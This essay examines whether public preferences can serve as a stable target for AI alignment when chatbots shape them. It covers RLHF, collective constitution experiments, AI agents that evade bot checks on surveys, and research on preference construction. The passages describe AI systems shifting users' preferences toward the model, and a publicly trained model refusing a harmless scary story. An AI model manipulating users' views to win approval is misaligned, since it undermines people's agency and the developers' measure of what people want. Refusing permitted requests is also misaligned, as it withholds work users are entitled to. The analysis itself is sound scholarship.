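# Are aggregated public preferences a stable target for AI alignment when AI systems shape them?

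## What would make public preferences a stable target for AI?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. For a single user, the simple aim is that the system should satisfy that person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of this approach, describes how it is usually extended to many people. The system should then satisfy their aggregate preferences, meaning some combination of what each of them wants. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer a very large public, so they ordinarily have many people's preferences to satisfy. Developers can ask many people to judge the system's answers, or they can write down principles for it to follow, sometimes after consulting the public.

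An alignment target is what developers train an AI system to satisfy. The people who supply the target may also use the system, and what they read and learn from it may change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes that the object of alignment is "neither fixed nor exogenous", where exogenous means originating outside the system. How strongly this conclusion applies depends partly on how developers turn many people's opinions into a target.

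### From human judgments to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful or careful. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls arguably the most common approach to alignment. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field, Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 on Atari games and robots. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

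After first training a model on example answers, developers collect comparisons. A person called an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons rather than numerical scores because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, scores tend to be inconsistent.

Nobody could judge every answer a chatbot will ever give, so developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. It assigns each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap in scores into a probability:

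P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, each should get half the picks. A should get about 73 per cent if it scores 1 point more than B, and about 88 per cent if it scores 2 points more. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible.

Finally, the developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The target is now a prediction of human approval, and no human looks at most of the answers.

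If everyone agreed, the reward model would be something like a measuring instrument. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people disagree, fitting one score per answer works like an election. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. This voting rule ranks an answer highly if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, so a broadly acceptable answer can beat one that a narrow majority prefers. People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people define even truthfulness, which looks like a consensus value, in varying and conflicting ways.

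Developers can replace part of the annotators' work with a written constitution, a set of principles they use to train a model and judge its behaviour. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has trained its models with one since 2023, and in January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of principles with a longer document that also gives reasons. Claude uses the document to produce training material: conversations in which the principles matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings can replace the human picks used in RLHF.

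Someone still has to decide what goes into a constitution. Halpern and colleagues remark that this raises the aggregation problem again, since the drafters have to combine views about principles and use discretion where the principles conflict. Anthropic wrote its own constitution, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expects to keep revising it. The earlier models thus had a small part in drafting the target for their successors. In an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public contributed the principles.

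### What can change when an answer changes

A preference is a person's ranking or evaluation of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry builds the concept from two comparisons, "better" and "equal in value to", and notes that people often have no complete ranking. Someone who knows which of five options she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or reveal preferences, such as a survey, a vote or a choice between two answers, and it may require her to rank those four anyway. Aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking, score or set of principles. A preference is endogenous if the process meant to satisfy it also produced or altered it.

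Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) observe in *Preference Change* that decision theory treated preferences as static for most of its history. If preferences can change, it matters what exactly has changed. Suppose a town asks its residents whether to close the high street to cars. One resident, Ana, would enjoy the quiet, which is worth 4 points to her, but she would lose 10 points if the shops lost trade, which she thinks is 60 per cent likely. Weighting the loss by its probability gives 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she answers no.

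Then Ana reads that shops in similar towns kept their customers, and she lowers her estimate to 20 per cent. The sum becomes 4 − 0.2 × 10 = +2, so she answers yes. Her belief has changed, but she cares about quiet and the shops as much as before. Suppose instead that she doesn't read this but has a child, and a calm street becomes worth 8 points to her. The sum is then 8 − 6 = +2, and she again answers yes, this time because a value has changed. In a third case, nothing about Ana changes, but the council sends out a new form that asks whether to "open the high street to people", and she ticks yes even though her total is still −2.

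Psychologists and survey researchers have documented this last kind of shift for decades. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which answers changed with the wording and order of the questions, and the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate but turn against it when told the equivalent mortality rate.

The council's spreadsheet records the same yes in all of Ana's cases. A reward model's training data would too, because a choice between two answers doesn't include the reason for it. A chatbot could bring about any of these cases, by passing on the news about the shops, by changing what Ana cares about over months of conversation, or just through how it phrases the question.

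These boundaries are not always sharp. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues object in *Preference Change* (a formal study, not Strohmaier and Messerli's book of the same title) that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They argue that preferences can also change when someone discovers a possibility they hadn't foreseen. Ana, for example, might never have thought of closing the street only at weekends. Kanwal and Tran add that people often form a preference only when asked for it, in which case there may have been no settled −2 for the council's form to record incorrectly.

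### The feedback loop

Training and influence together make a cycle:

1. Elicit: developers ask people to compare answers, vote on principles or respond to a consultation.
2. Train: they turn the results into a reward model or a constitution, and train a system to satisfy it.
3. Deploy: the public uses the system.
4. Influence: some people's preferences come to differ from what they would have been without it.

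Developers then repeat the first step, asking people whom the system has already influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same dynamic, in which language models repeatedly learn from human preference data while their output influences human preferences. Unlike model collapse, in which quality declines when developers train models on text that other models wrote, this effect passes through people. According to the paper, the influence is not necessarily harmful or irreversible.

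Collecting a second round of human feedback is ordinary engineering practice. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes developers taking the updated language model, gathering more feedback and refining the scores to improve both the answers and the reward model. If the updated model also writes the answers that annotators compare, it affects the options they choose from and possibly the annotators themselves.

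Still, AI systems do not necessarily shape the preferences used to align them. If a developer collects judgments only once, the resulting system cannot influence that data, though the data will age. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to this arrangement, in which a limited pool of annotators supplies preferences at one point in time and the resulting model serves billions of people whose needs keep changing. The systems' influence would also be weak if survey respondents rarely used them, or if using them changed respondents very little.

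In the fourth step, influence means the difference between people's opinions with the system and what their opinions would be without it. Opinions also change for other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, cite research on how the security of people's formative years shapes their priorities: scarcity favours conformity and safety, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. A poll that finds new opinions a year after a chatbot's launch therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot changed them.

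### Convergence, independence and authority

"Stable" can mean several things, and some notation helps distinguish them. T(n) is the target after round n of the loop. U(n) is the target that the same elicitation and aggregation procedure would have produced by the same date if the system had influenced no one.

The target shows *convergence* if T(n) stops changing after repeated rounds, and *independence* if T(n) equals U(n). An independent target can still change, because U(n) may change as people's lives do. The public's preferences have *authority* if they give good reason to make the system follow them. Comparing T(n) with U(n) is not enough to establish whether they do.

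Public preferences can become stable and still depend on the AI system they are meant to guide. In an invented example, the public is asked how readily an assistant should volunteer its own opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average preference is 70, and the model's behaviour is at 40. In each round, retraining moves the model a third of the way towards the public, while users get used to the model and move a third of the way towards it. After one round the public is at 60 and the model at 50. After two they are at about 57 and 53, and both eventually settle at 55. An auditor at that point would find a steady target and a model that matches it, even though the public would still be at 70 without the system.

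A target can also change without losing its authority. Suppose a citizens' panel wants a health assistant to recommend a common painkiller freely. A trial then finds that long use damages the kidneys, and the panel asks for warnings instead. The panel changed the target for a good reason, so developers have at least as much reason to follow it as before. This seems true even if most members learned about the trial from the assistant, in which case the new target would not be independent of the assistant.

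A preference also doesn't gain authority just because it formed independently of AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists anti-social preferences among the known difficulties of the field, and people held many of those before chatbots existed.

A developer could achieve both convergence and independence by surveying the public once, before release, and never updating the result. In the painkiller case, the assistant would then keep recommending the drug without a warning. Tomašev and colleagues, who simulate populations in which everyone has a personal assistant, similarly warn that an assistant that holds its users to an outdated model of their values can stop them from adapting when circumstances change.

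Each property needs a different kind of evidence. Repeated surveys can show whether a target has converged. Testing independence requires a comparison with people the system has not reached. Such people become harder to find as use spreads, which is one reason researchers also use formal models of influence. Establishing authority requires an argument about which changes in people's preferences are acceptable, and approval ratings cannot provide one. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they point out that expressed preferences alone cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want.

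If a developer consults the public every year and retrains the system on the results, approval may rise because the system has moved towards what people want, because people have moved towards the system, or both. If both have happened, does the developer still have good reason to follow the public's latest preferences?

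## How does public opinion become a training target, and can AI distort the record?

Whether a developer should follow the public's latest preferences depends partly on how those preferences reach the model. The most fully documented case is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the many decisions the team made, stage by stage.

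### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the national population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. The filter also removed many of the people whom AI had barely reached, who are needed to test whether public opinion is independent of AI. This may have mattered little at the time, since people can read about chatbots without being influenced by one, but it would matter more if a developer used the same filter in a later round.

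Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and add statements for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

The researchers supplied the first 21 statements as examples, seven of them drawn from the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude. They think these examples probably didn't affect the outcome much, because they soon made up only a small part of a large pool. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution in recognisable wording. Five of those nine came from Claude's existing constitution, so an earlier training target supplied some of the text of the new one. The public might have proposed the nine statements anyway. Several participants, for example, submitted their own versions of the statement that AI shouldn't cause harm.

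Moderators then cut the pool to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and demands that no constitution could implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement is the estimated chance that a random member of A agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for B:

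score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

If 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so about three-quarters of all participants would support this statement, and it would easily win an ordinary vote. Multiplying the two figures gives the smaller group something close to a veto.

The scores have no natural cut-off, so the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They did this partly because they expected training to go more smoothly with a document of similar length. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which would narrowly exclude a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups (a score of 0.7225).

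Some popular statements fell further short of the cutoff. According to the website Democracy Technologies, 56 per cent of participants wanted the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25 per cent did not. For actively addressing historical injustices, the figures were 58 and 27 per cent. The rule excluded both statements, even though each had more than twice as many supporters as opponents. It also excluded a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The resulting document covers only what both groups accept, although users will also ask a chatbot about issues the groups dispute.

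Finally, the researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They counted each idea once, however strongly people felt about it, and did not say which principle takes priority when two conflict.

### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public's constitution and another with Anthropic's. They used the same data, settings and number of training steps for both, so any difference between the models should come from the principles.

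About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

The models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent correct for the public's model and 72.4 for the baseline) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters who talked to both found no significant difference in helpfulness. On another measure, the baseline scored 22 points and the public's model 0, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The paper labels this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model the raters favoured. The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories.

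On questions from US opinion surveys, however, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the baseline's answers were. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as its principles on impartiality would suggest. If they are right, the model scored lower for staying out of politics, even where people wanted it to.

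The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so they looked at examples. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the baseline model wrote one and the public's model refused. One of the public's principles reads "Choose the response that is least scary." People who voted for this principle may have been thinking of menacing machines rather than ghost stories, but their votes don't show which they meant.

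### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and found that they largely agreed with it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary report, puts the agreement at 80 per cent and says the participants came from more than 50 countries. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

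In Anthropic's experiment, a formula determined which statements were included, and the researchers used their discretion mostly before and after that step. OpenAI used its discretion to decide how to handle the disagreements themselves. This lets a company reject a popular proposal that is dangerous or impossible to carry out, but it also means that the public's view changes the target only where the company accepts the change.

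The 2025 survey followed earlier efforts to collect public views on AI. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to submit and rank risks from AI, according to Democracy Technologies. The organisers called OpenAI a "committed audience", and the company welcomed the exercise but named no specific steps in response. OpenAI had also invited outside teams to test democratic methods, and it funded ten of nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reported that 85 per cent of one team's participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they had chosen. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

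OpenAI has therefore consulted the public more than once. But it asked people to rank risks in 2023 and to judge model behaviour in 2025, so comparing the results would not show whether preferences had settled or drifted.

These consultations also did not bind the companies. Democracy Technologies noted that the model trained on the public's constitution was not available to the public and had no direct effect on the products people could use. Anthropic later wrote its 2026 constitution itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, but this does not commit it to following the results. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for participatory versions of Constitutional AI and found only the one with US participants.

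### Asking about goals instead of behaviour

Ana's answer about closing the high street combined what she valued with what she expected to happen to the shops. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) regard this mixture as a basic flaw in asking the public how an AI system should behave. Someone who wants users in a health crisis to survive may still prefer the more dangerous of two answers because she is wrong about which one will help.

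They therefore ask the public to decide on objectives, meaning outcomes to bring about, outcomes to avoid and values to respect. Experts then write the rules of behaviour that they expect to achieve those objectives. The trial covered chatbot conversations about mental health in three categories, ranging from general information to high-risk cases.

About 300 Americans discussed the subject on an online platform. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support across different groups, and mental health experts spent two hours refining the drafts. Another 300 or so Americans then voted on them. An objective passed if it had the support of more than 75 per cent of all voters and more than 66 per cent in every group. Overall support for the final sets of objectives was between 96 and 98 per cent.

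Seven mental health experts then helped produce between 9 and 27 rules for each category. They also judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and these judgments became the rules' weights. A language model rates how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the overall score is the weighted average. If an answer follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On 65 test answers, these scores correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' ratings of how well the answers served the objectives.

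The 96 per cent figure measures agreement on the objectives. The public never voted on the rules, and people who share an objective can still object to a rule that experts derive from it. Konya and colleagues note that an earlier, similar process, which asked people to support an actual policy, reached 76 per cent, and they suspect that objectives are easier to agree on.

One advantage of the split is that objectives should hold up better than detailed instructions when AI changes people's beliefs. For example, false news from a chatbot about the shops could easily change Ana's vote on closing the street, but is much less likely to change her vote on whether the shops should survive. Objectives offer no such protection if the chatbot changes how much Ana cares about quiet. A chatbot could also influence the beliefs of the experts who write the rules.

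### Agreement on a word

Both Collective Constitutional AI and Chain of Alignment keep the statements that hardly anyone rejects, which favors vague ones. One of the public's 75 principles is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", and Konya and colleagues object that applying it requires a value judgment, which the model then makes instead of the public.

Even a request for truthfulness can mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied such requests in PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. Most of those who asked for it used words like "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating. Among those who did elaborate, some wanted to hear all sides so that they could judge for themselves,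 and others wanted expert consensus from reliable sources. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and saw political correctness as an obstacle to it.

An answer that reports the expert consensus on a vaccine's safety would satisfy one of these people and look like evasion or censorship to another. In one conversation in the dataset, a user treated accurate replies about Covid vaccines as propaganda. All of these people could still vote "agree" on the statement that an AI should tell the truth. The public's constitution contains that principle, but it also favors the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". The model determines which of the two prevails in a conversation about vaccines.

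A principle of this kind could keep the same wording and approval for years even as the model or the public came to interpret it differently, changing the behaviour it stood for. If the vote were repeated, the target would still look stable.

Of the respondents who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Respondents agreed far more about influence. Of the 282 people who brought up AI that pushes opinions or is biased, 265 opposed it. This figure combines influence and bias, so it doesn't measure either one separately, but it suggests that many people would object to a system that changed their views in order to satisfy them.

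These answers were brief, averaging about 40 words, and probably reflected what was on people's minds that day. What people choose can also differ from what they request. In a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user picked the answer with the most factual mistakes. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward the mistakes.

### Answers written by machines

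The answers so far have come from people who meant them, at least in some sense. But AI can also change the record without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Ana has a chatbot fill in the council's form, and it writes that she supports closing the street. The record now contains a yes, although her own total is still −2.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways AI can end up answering surveys. A person may get help from a language model with some answers, usually the open-ended ones. A person may also give a survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a website by itself, and let it complete the whole survey. Or an agent may hold an account with a survey company and take surveys repeatedly with no human involved, which is much harder to arrange.

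In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that could complete surveys by itself. It got past almost every standard method of catching bots, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In his abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

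Westwood had shown what an agent could do, but not how many agents were doing it. In April 2026, researchers led by Andrew Gordon released a study of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of these as probably not human, compared with about 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor. Gordon attributes them to the crude scripts that have troubled online surveys for years, because the chatbots his team tested did better than humans on nearly every measure.

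Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study, made the detection tool and employs Gordon. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, and he objects that external researchers cannot check the claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

In tests, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. Even with no errors in 124 cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2.4 per cent. The under 1 per cent of responses flagged at those twelve companies could therefore all be false alarms, with no AI agents among the respondents. The tool may also have missed some agents if they were better disguised than the five systems in the test.

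Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, argue that Westwood's agent passed isolated checks but never had to build a credible account history on a platform that looks for suspicious patterns. They also complain that he withheld his code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. The most reassuring measurement and the sharpest criticism thus come partly from the same people, who have a declared interest. Their point about account histories still seems logically sound to me, because passing a survey once doesn't show that an agent could operate undetected for months.

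 Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting the situation even a couple of months ahead.

### Help with the wording, or with the answer

People who use a chatbot for some of their answers are a more common problem than agents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 participants in July and August 2025, and recorded when people copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. They suspected AI use in 8 per cent of responses on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but found no agents. They counted anyone who seemed to have used a language model for at least one written answer, so their results are compatible with the 16 per cent in Gordon's study, which looked for surveys that no human had completed.

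Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the definition. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have been moving their own text, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

Xu and Malkin's results suggest that chatbots do more than correct people's grammar, and that this matters for alignment. When participants described how drone operators should treat their data, 29.6 per cent of the apparently unaided answers asked for deletion, compared with 11.1 per cent of the suspected AI answers. The suspected answers were also longer, covered more themes and resembled one another more closely. On multiple-choice questions, the participants suspected of using AI were less likely to support strict rules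 on data. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether that reflects the chatbots' leanings or careless clicking by people in a hurry. In either case, a developer who took the answers at face value would underestimate how much the public cares about privacy.

The rule for combining answers affects how much damage bots can do. A rule that protects minorities from being outvoted also lets a minority of bots block a statement that most people support. Suppose 95 per cent of real people in both Polis groups support a statement, giving it a score of 0.90. If 16 per cent of the accounts in each group were bots programmed to reject it, support would fall to about 80 per cent and the score to 0.64, below the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI. If only 1 per cent were bots, the score would be 0.88 and the statement would survive. This example is hypothetical, and bots that clicked at random would do less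 harm to any one statement.

Researchers have some defences against AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, but the drop from 8 per cent could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but many people typed useless answers instead. Westwood argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participants already exists and that pollsters need the will to use it. Verification would stop AI agents, but a verified human could still paste in a chatbot's answer.

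### Summaries of what people said

Even when every answer is genuine, someone has to condense thousands of them into a usable list, and developers can increasingly use AI systems for this. In Chain of Alignment, GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the objectives. Experts revised the draft and the public voted on the result, so a bad objective could be removed. A concern that GPT-4 had left out would have been harder to notice because people could only vote on the objectives listed.

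In a rare direct comparison, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a language model and a human each label the values in all 1,500 PRISM answers. The two agreed moderately well, about as well as two humans did on a smaller sample, and nine of the ten most common values were the same on both lists. But the model applied labels more freely, so using its labels alone would have made support for many values look wider than it did to the human. When the researchers let a model invent its own categories as it read, the categories were good at first but became vague or repetitive as it read more answers.

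The human reader had also seen the model's labels before making her final pass. She said this made her more alert to one category, requests for an obedient AI. As an independent check, a second person labeled a tenth of the answers without seeing the model's labels.

Such a check is possible because the original answers still exist. Huang and colleagues published their participants' statements and votes, and OpenAI released the data from its 2025 survey, so others can recount the answers and dispute the summary. But if a chatbot changed people's views before they answered, the data contain no record of their earlier views.

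## Were people's preferences settled before AI?

The missing record of people's earlier views matters less if those views were never settled. Long before chatbots existed, social scientists had reasons to doubt that they were.

### Choosing and pricing

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They repeated the experiment with people gambling their own money in a Las Vegas casino, which they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). Players first chose between pairs of bets such as these:

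- Safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Later, the players saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it than for the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed 53 complete games by 44 players, seven of whom worked as dealers in Las Vegas. Among the favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they then put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal happened in only 25 of 255 cases (10 per cent), so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people naming a price start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't adjust it down enough.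 People choosing between two bets don't have that starting point.

According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people's preferences reverse. They designed their experiments to address thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the original studies, and still found reversals. Researchers eventually eliminated reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when a person fills in a survey about chatbots.

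Questions of public policy can produce the same effect. In another study that Slovic describes, 67 per cent of participants chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and had to fill it in so that both were equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the more expensive programme. A government could claim majority support for either programme, depending on how it asked.

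Slovic concludes that when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people often construct a preference while answering. He thinks that when people choose between options, they give extra weight to whatever seems most important, such as lives saved, partly because this is easy to justify. If so, a developer who switches from asking annotators to compare answers to asking them for numerical ratings could change the reward model's ranking, even if the annotators are careful and none has changed their mind. It's not obvious which ranking would be the true one.

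### Answers without opinions

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) raised a more basic worry about surveys, that many people change their answers when asked again. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same political questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice in a row, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by flipping a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

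Converse found that people's first and second answers predicted their third about equally well. If people had changed their minds over the years, their second answers should have been the better predictor. He proposed instead that some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, but fitted the other questions less well.

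Let s be the share of people with a fixed opinion on a typical question. If the model were exactly right, all of them would give the same answer twice, and half of the others would do so by chance, so s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65 and s = 0.30. The other 70% would have no real opinion. Political scientists came to call the answers such people give non-attitudes.

Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised a topic themselves in their interviews and found that their answers to the same questions were much more stable. He called the people with real opinions on a topic its "issue public." None of the eight issue publics he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and different topics engaged different people.

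A poll can look steady even if most of the answers are random. Suppose 30 per cent of people have a settled opinion on a proposal and favour it by 60 to 40, while the other 70 per cent answer at random and split evenly. Total support is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53 per cent. A large poll would find about 53 per cent every year, even though many individuals would have switched sides between polls. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the target had converged.

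### What markets and schools do to people

Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other economic institutions change what people want. Economists have usually taken preferences as given, and he acknowledges some good reasons for this, including a healthy suspicion of governments that try to engineer people's minds. He doesn't count a change in behavior as a change in preferences if people are only responding to different incentives. A new preference has to carry over into other situations.

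Bowles describes five mechanisms:

- Institutions frame choices. In one experiment, people who had $10 to divide with someone else offered less when they had earned the role in a quiz and the experimenters called the division an "exchange".
- Payment can crowd out other motives. Swiss citizens became less willing to host a nuclear waste facility when researchers proposed compensation.
- Markets affect which norms survive. A reputation for generosity is worth less among strangers who will never meet again.
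- Work shapes character. Swedish workers whose jobs became more passive between 1968 and 1974 also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.
- Institutions change whom people learn from. Mass schooling moved much of children's upbringing from their families to a central system, which made it more conformist.

He acknowledges that few of these mechanisms have enough evidence to convince a determined sceptic. He knows of no evidence, for example, that the effects of framing last. The Swedish study comes closer to his standard, because the change carried over from work to the rest of life. In a later experiment, Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found that anonymity and market competition both made people less concerned about others, which fits the third mechanism.

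If Bowles is even partly right, outside influences have always shaped people's preferences. Even U(n), the target without the system's influence, would reflect decades of schooling, work and shopping.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good measure of justice. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, so a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference and distinguishes it from a deliberate decision to want less, such as a Stoic might make, because the fox's wants change without his noticing.

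The fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them would give the same answer in every survey, and he would mean it. His preference is stable, and no AI system has influenced it, but it is still a poor reason to keep the grapes from him. Similarly, people who use a chatbot that refuses to discuss medication might stop wanting to discuss it, and then say in a survey that they're happy with the chatbot. If people's wants adapted completely to whatever was on offer, any chatbot would satisfy them, and their preferences couldn't help a developer choose between designs.

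The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this kind of reasoning to government in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). Laws and available options help shape what people want, so a government that simply follows existing preferences is accepting the results of earlier laws and injustices rather than being neutral. Sunstein argued that a democracy may sometimes act against people's private choices when their preferences have adapted to unfairly limited options, when they are addicted or short-sighted, or when citizens collectively want something better than what they choose as consumers. People may vote to fund serious television and then watch comedies, and he saw nothing undemocratic in respecting the vote. Likewise, the public could reasonably ask for chatbots that correct their users' mistakes, even if users often pick the more flattering answer.

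Charles Lindblom was less optimistic about the vote itself. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he described a circularity in democracies with powerful businesses. Voters and consumers are supposed to control business, but business spends heavily to influence what they want, so the public may end up demanding what business was already willing to provide. Lindblom thought the problem was worst on the largest questions, such as whether the economy should rest on private enterprise at all, because businesses and politicians mostly agree on them. They argue openly about lesser matters, so voters hear several sides.

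Some evidence counts against a strong version of this. Bowles cites studies in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap. John Zaller, a political scientist known for a model in which the public takes its opinions from elites, later wrote that he had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Some of these opinions may not show up in surveys because people can't put them into words.

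### Is shaping by AI any different?

Something shapes every preference, so the older research answers one complaint about AI, that it is corrupting opinions that used to be entirely people's own. One might go further and infer that shaping by AI raises no new problem. Kanwal and Tran also point out that societies shape some preferences on purpose, for example by teaching children to be fair or discouraging people from smoking.

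But the inference fails. Upbringing shapes every judge's opinions, yet people would still object if one side in a lawsuit paid for the judge's holiday. They would object because of who is influencing the judge and what the judge is about to decide. Four differences between AI and earlier influences on people's preferences could matter.

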